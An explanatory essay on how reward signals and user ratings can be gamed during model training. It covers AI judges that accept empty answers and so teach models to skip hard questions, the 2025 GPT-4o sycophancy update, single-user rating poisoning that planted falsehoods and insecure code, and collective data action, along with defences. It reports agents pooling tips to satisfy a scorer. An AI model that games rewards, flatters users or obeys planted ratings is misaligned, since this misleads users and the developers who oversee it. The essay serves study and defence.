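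How much a judge's error harms training depends on how often the model can earn the reward honestly. Suppose a judge accepts empty responses 10% of the time. On average, an empty response earns far less than an attempt on questions the model solves 60% of the time, but five times as much on questions it solves only 2% of the time. Training therefore teaches the model to leave the hardest questions blank.

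Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by retraining. They took 20,000 questions, had a model write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. Two new judges trained on these and 160,000 existing examples accepted almost no empty responses, including ones that weren't in the training data. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

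Simpler remedies were less reliable. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote of several judgements, did not consistently help, presumably because a judge tends to repeat its errors. However, leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially.

An applicant could use the same weakness, but anyone who read the submission would notice, so random human checks should catch it quickly. During training, however, there may be nobody reading the outputs. AI agents under evaluation have also pooled information about how to satisfy a scorer, according to a report by the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

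### How user ratings helped make ChatGPT a flatterer

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could favor flattery without users coordinating. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

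A small change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 1.5 points higher on user ratings. The flattering answer then scores 0.25 points lower overall if user ratings make up 30% of the total, and 0.25 points higher if they make up 50%. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the errors are all in the same direction, like those of applicants who all believe that an AI favours analytical people.

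OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Results were generally good in its automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just started using as a reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users in the trial liked it.

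This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of other changes, such as those to the chatbot's memory. Still, it is good evidence that ratings can mislead a developer even when everyone rates honestly.

### How much one user can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could deliberately change a model for everyone. The simulated user couldn't write the model's answers, but could phrase questions so that the model sometimes gave a false answer, then rate the false answers up and the true ones down. The researchers mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a small open model on them.

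Given two options, the trained model chose a false statement about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model also wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that score would not have noticed these problems.

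Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suspect this is because the planted ratings all push in the same direction, while most of the ordinary ones are about something else.

For example, suppose a product collects 10,000 ratings a week, but only ten concern a particular medicine. If eight of those ten favour the accurate answer, six extra ratings for the false one would produce a tie, regardless of the other 9,990.

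The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words. In tests with up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them planted, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were planted, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. The attack also had much less effect with a second training method, DPO, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers.

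A few hundred ratings may therefore be enough to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do, such as writing insecure code. The experiments offer much less evidence that ratings can teach it new falsehoods. The researchers used small models and couldn't test whatever filters commercial developers apply.

### Algorithmic collective action

The user in that experiment supplied hundreds of ratings. When each person supplies only one record, such as a résumé, changing what a model learns generally takes a group. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied how large the group has to be. Their theory reverses the order of events in strategic classification, because people change their data before the evaluator learns its rule from it.

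Suppose a job platform trains a classifier on past résumés to predict who has a certain skill. Members of a collective add a rare, harmless pattern to their résumés and label themselves as having the skill. If the classifier learns to associate the pattern with the skill, anyone who later adds the pattern will get the label. Hardt and colleagues call this "planting a signal". Their term for the smallest group that can reach a given level of success is "critical mass".

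They prove a minimum level of success, which Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate as:

success ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε] / (1 − 2ε)

- Success is the share of people who would get the target label if they added the pattern.
- α (alpha) is the share of the training data that comes from members.
- ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary records that already contain the pattern.
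- Δ (delta) measures the competition from other labels. Among ordinary records with the pattern, it is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the target label.
- ε (epsilon) measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one for its training data. It is 0 for a perfect classifier and has to be below 0.5.

Hardt and colleagues corrected the part involving ε in a 2024 revision. For a perfect classifier, the last fraction is simply Δ.

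Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 résumés come from members, so α is 1%. One in 1,000 ordinary résumés already contains the pattern, and Δ is 0.5. The guaranteed success is 1 − (0.99/0.01) × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 95%.

The collective can be so small because the classifier learns about the pattern only from résumés that contain it. All 1,000 members' résumés do, compared with about 99 other people's. The guarantee is below 100% because those 99 people may have similar résumés and could outnumber the members among résumés of that kind.

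| Members' share of the data | Ordinary résumés with the pattern | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | None |

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 of them for training. When members of the collective could change both the text and the skill label, they succeeded consistently with fewer than 125 altered résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data. When members could change only the text, about 10% of the people who already had the target label needed to take part, which was 1 to 5% of everyone. Even then, the collective couldn't reliably make the target skill the model's first choice.

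The harder version, in which people can't choose their own labels, is more realistic for most job applicants. People who rate a chatbot do choose the label, because it is their rating. But the theorem covers classifiers, so it doesn't guarantee the same success against a chatbot that learns from several reward signals.

### What limits a collective

People have less reason to join a campaign if outsiders benefit too. In a simple model from Hardt and colleagues, success is worth S to a member, taking part costs c, and outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S is greater than c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, S has to exceed 0.4. If they get 90%, S has to exceed 2, which is impossible when complete success is worth 1. A campaign that helps outsiders almost as much as members therefore depends on people who care about more than their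 own gain.

Members of a collective also take a risk if they change their data without knowing whether it will work. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how members can pool their original data to calculate in advance a guarantee of how well the change will work. The estimates become more precise with more members. In the simplest case, the margin at 95% confidence is about 12 percentage points with 100 people and about 1.2 with 10,000.

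A group with 1% of the users has 100 members on a platform of 10,000 people and 10,000 on a platform of a million. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. They tested this only on artificial data, and a larger group may be harder to coordinate.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to cases where several collectives act at once. Suppose a second group, also with 1% of the data, joins the earlier example. If both groups want the same label, the first group's guarantee stays at about 95%. If they want different labels, it falls to about 75% when a fifth of the second group's résumés happen to contain the first group's pattern, and there is no guarantee when all of them do.

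A collective may not know what other groups are planning. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) lets each group calculate its own guarantee with only partial knowledge of the others. The less a group knows, the more cautious its estimate must be. The guarantees held in tests on artificial data and US census data, although the researchers made the coordinated changes themselves.

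A group's own mistakes can reduce its success as much as rivals can. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who misread the instructions, for example by using the wrong character. In a group with 0.5% of the data, success fell from nearly 100% to just under 60% as the share of members who got both the text and the label wrong rose to half. When members got only the text wrong, success fell much less.

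A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one twice as large with a 40% error rate, even though the larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.30% of the data, compared with 0.225%). This suggests that members who make mistakes can weaken the others' efforts. Advice tends to lose detail as it spreads, so a popular campaign may have less effect than a small, careful one.

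### Why it is hard to make honest rating the best choice

A person who wants a model to suit their own tastes may exaggerate them. Suppose five people report how long they want a chatbot's answers to be, and the developer uses the average. Their true preferences are 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 words, so honest reports average 400. The fifth person can report 1,600 words instead of 600, which raises the average to 600, the length they wanted.

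If the developer uses the median, the middle value, answers stay at 400 words despite the same lie. In this example, nobody can get a result they like better by lying. Economists call such a method "strategyproof".

Answers differ in many ways besides length, which makes the problem much harder. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a developer who wants to maximise people's average satisfaction. They prove that with one existing method, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't really matter to anyone.

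With k raters, a fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible satisfaction, however much data the developer collects. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. In this setting, the theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. With 100 raters, the other 99 may hate the result in the first case, and both options may be bad in the second.

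Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses behaviour that would still do well if the estimates were somewhat wrong. Under certain conditions, raters gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. But each person has to rate many varied answers, which most chatbot users never do, so the method may suit a paid panel better than a thumbs-up button.

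These results describe worst cases and assume that raters know how to exploit the method, so they don't show how often people lie. But they mean that a developer can't expect a cleverer way of combining ratings to solve the whole problem.

### Defences and what they cost

#### Limits on influence

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can contribute. With a limit of five a week, someone who wanted to add 200 ratings in one week would need 40 accounts. But the developer also loses information from honest people who rate many answers, some of whom may be experts.

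A developer can also limit how much any one record changes the model. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this using differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data that caps each record's effect during training and adds random noise. On all four datasets, including résumés, a collective needed more members to succeed when the settings were stricter. Stricter settings also made the model less accurate, and Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't prevent significant collective influence this way without making its model uncompetitive. The limit applies to each record, so someone who submits 200 ratings can still influence the model through each of them.

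Capping a group's total weight is riskier. If 500 blind users report the same fault with a screen reader, their ratings will look coordinated, and the cap would discount the people who know about the problem.

#### Delayed use

A rating can't change a model until the developer trains on it. Waiting 30 days before training leaves time to spot a sudden campaign and remove its ratings before they have any effect. Amazon usually failed to remove fake reviews that early. But the delay also means the model takes longer to learn from honest complaints.

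Waiting can also show whether people are still happy with an answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failed update, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that pleases someone today and harms them next week, but not with flattery that keeps people satisfied for months.

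#### Held-out human judgement

A developer can ask people who don't use the product to compare answers from the old and new models, without telling them which is which. If the reward model's scores keep rising but these judges no longer prefer the new answers, the model being trained is probably learning to exploit the reward. A test with 400 comparisons has a margin of error of about five percentage points and takes about 33 hours at five minutes per comparison.

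The developer shouldn't train on these judgements, or they will become another target. The judges may also like flattery, so they need written criteria and enough time to check facts. And the developer has to act on the results. OpenAI's expert testers warned it before the 2025 launch, but it gave more weight to the users' ratings.

An AI judge needs a separate test before each training run. The developer can send it thousands of empty or irrelevant answers to varied questions. If it accepts none of 3,000, its true error rate on such answers is probably below 0.1%. New kinds of bad answers may still get through, so someone should also read a sample of the answers that earn the highest rewards during training.

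#### Checks for coordinated ratings

The methods for finding linked accounts and shared wording also work for ratings. A developer can look for accounts that repeatedly rate the same unusual claim, or for a burst of ratings on a subject that normally gets few. It can also exclude ratings of answers that mostly repeat text from the user's prompt, since a user can easily plant a claim that way, but this exclusion would also discard many honest ratings of translations, summaries and edited text.

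A developer who suspects a group of ratings can train two small models, one with those ratings and one without, and compare their answers. If the answers barely differ, the developer has little reason to investigate anyone. If they differ a lot, people should judge which answers are better before the developer removes any ratings. A small model may not respond to the ratings as the full one would, but training the full one twice is expensive.

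### When a collective has a fair case

Coordination alone doesn't make ratings illegitimate. Hardt and colleagues say they don't treat collectives as attackers, because members are pursuing their own interests on platforms with different goals. A freelancer has little power to negotiate how a platform ranks people, and changing data together with other freelancers may be one of the few ways to put pressure on it. In the #DeclineNow campaign, which Battiloro and colleagues mention, DoorDash delivery drivers agreed to turn down low-paid orders.

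Groups can also try to make a rule fairer. Hardt and colleagues show that a group can teach a classifier to ignore information such as a sensitive demographic feature. Other groups promote artists or authors whose work they think an algorithm has suppressed. Of 100 people surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other users saw.

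Such campaigns sometimes correct a real error. A recommendation system with limited data may learn what most people like and recommend it to everyone. Fedorova and colleagues prove that if enough mainstream users interact with niche content, the system can learn to recommend it to those who want it without making recommendations worse for others. The platform can also benefit, through better recommendations or more activity.

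They also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site for readers. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, far more than a real campaign would probably recruit.

The argument against collectives is that their success may harm other people. If members plant a pattern that gets unqualified applicants labeled as skilled, employers and honest applicants lose. When fans push a song up a ranking, other musicians' songs fall. The same methods work for a company that hires people to praise its products, or a group that wants a chatbot to repeat a lie.

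An operator can start by asking whether the participants are real users acting for themselves, whether their ratings reflect what they actually want, and who would be worse off if they succeeded. These questions help distinguish a drivers' campaign over pay from fake accounts promoting an investment. Many cases will be less clear, and the operator has an interest in the answer, so someone outside the company should review decisions to discard a large group's ratings.

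Operators can also use defences as an excuse to ignore people. Solanki and colleagues warn that a platform could use privacy as a pretext for weakening collectives, although they found no specific evidence of this. An operator that limits a group's influence should explain why and give the group's members another way to complain. For example, if drivers believe a system penalises them for refusing unsafe jobs, the operator can test that claim directly and correct the rule if they are right.
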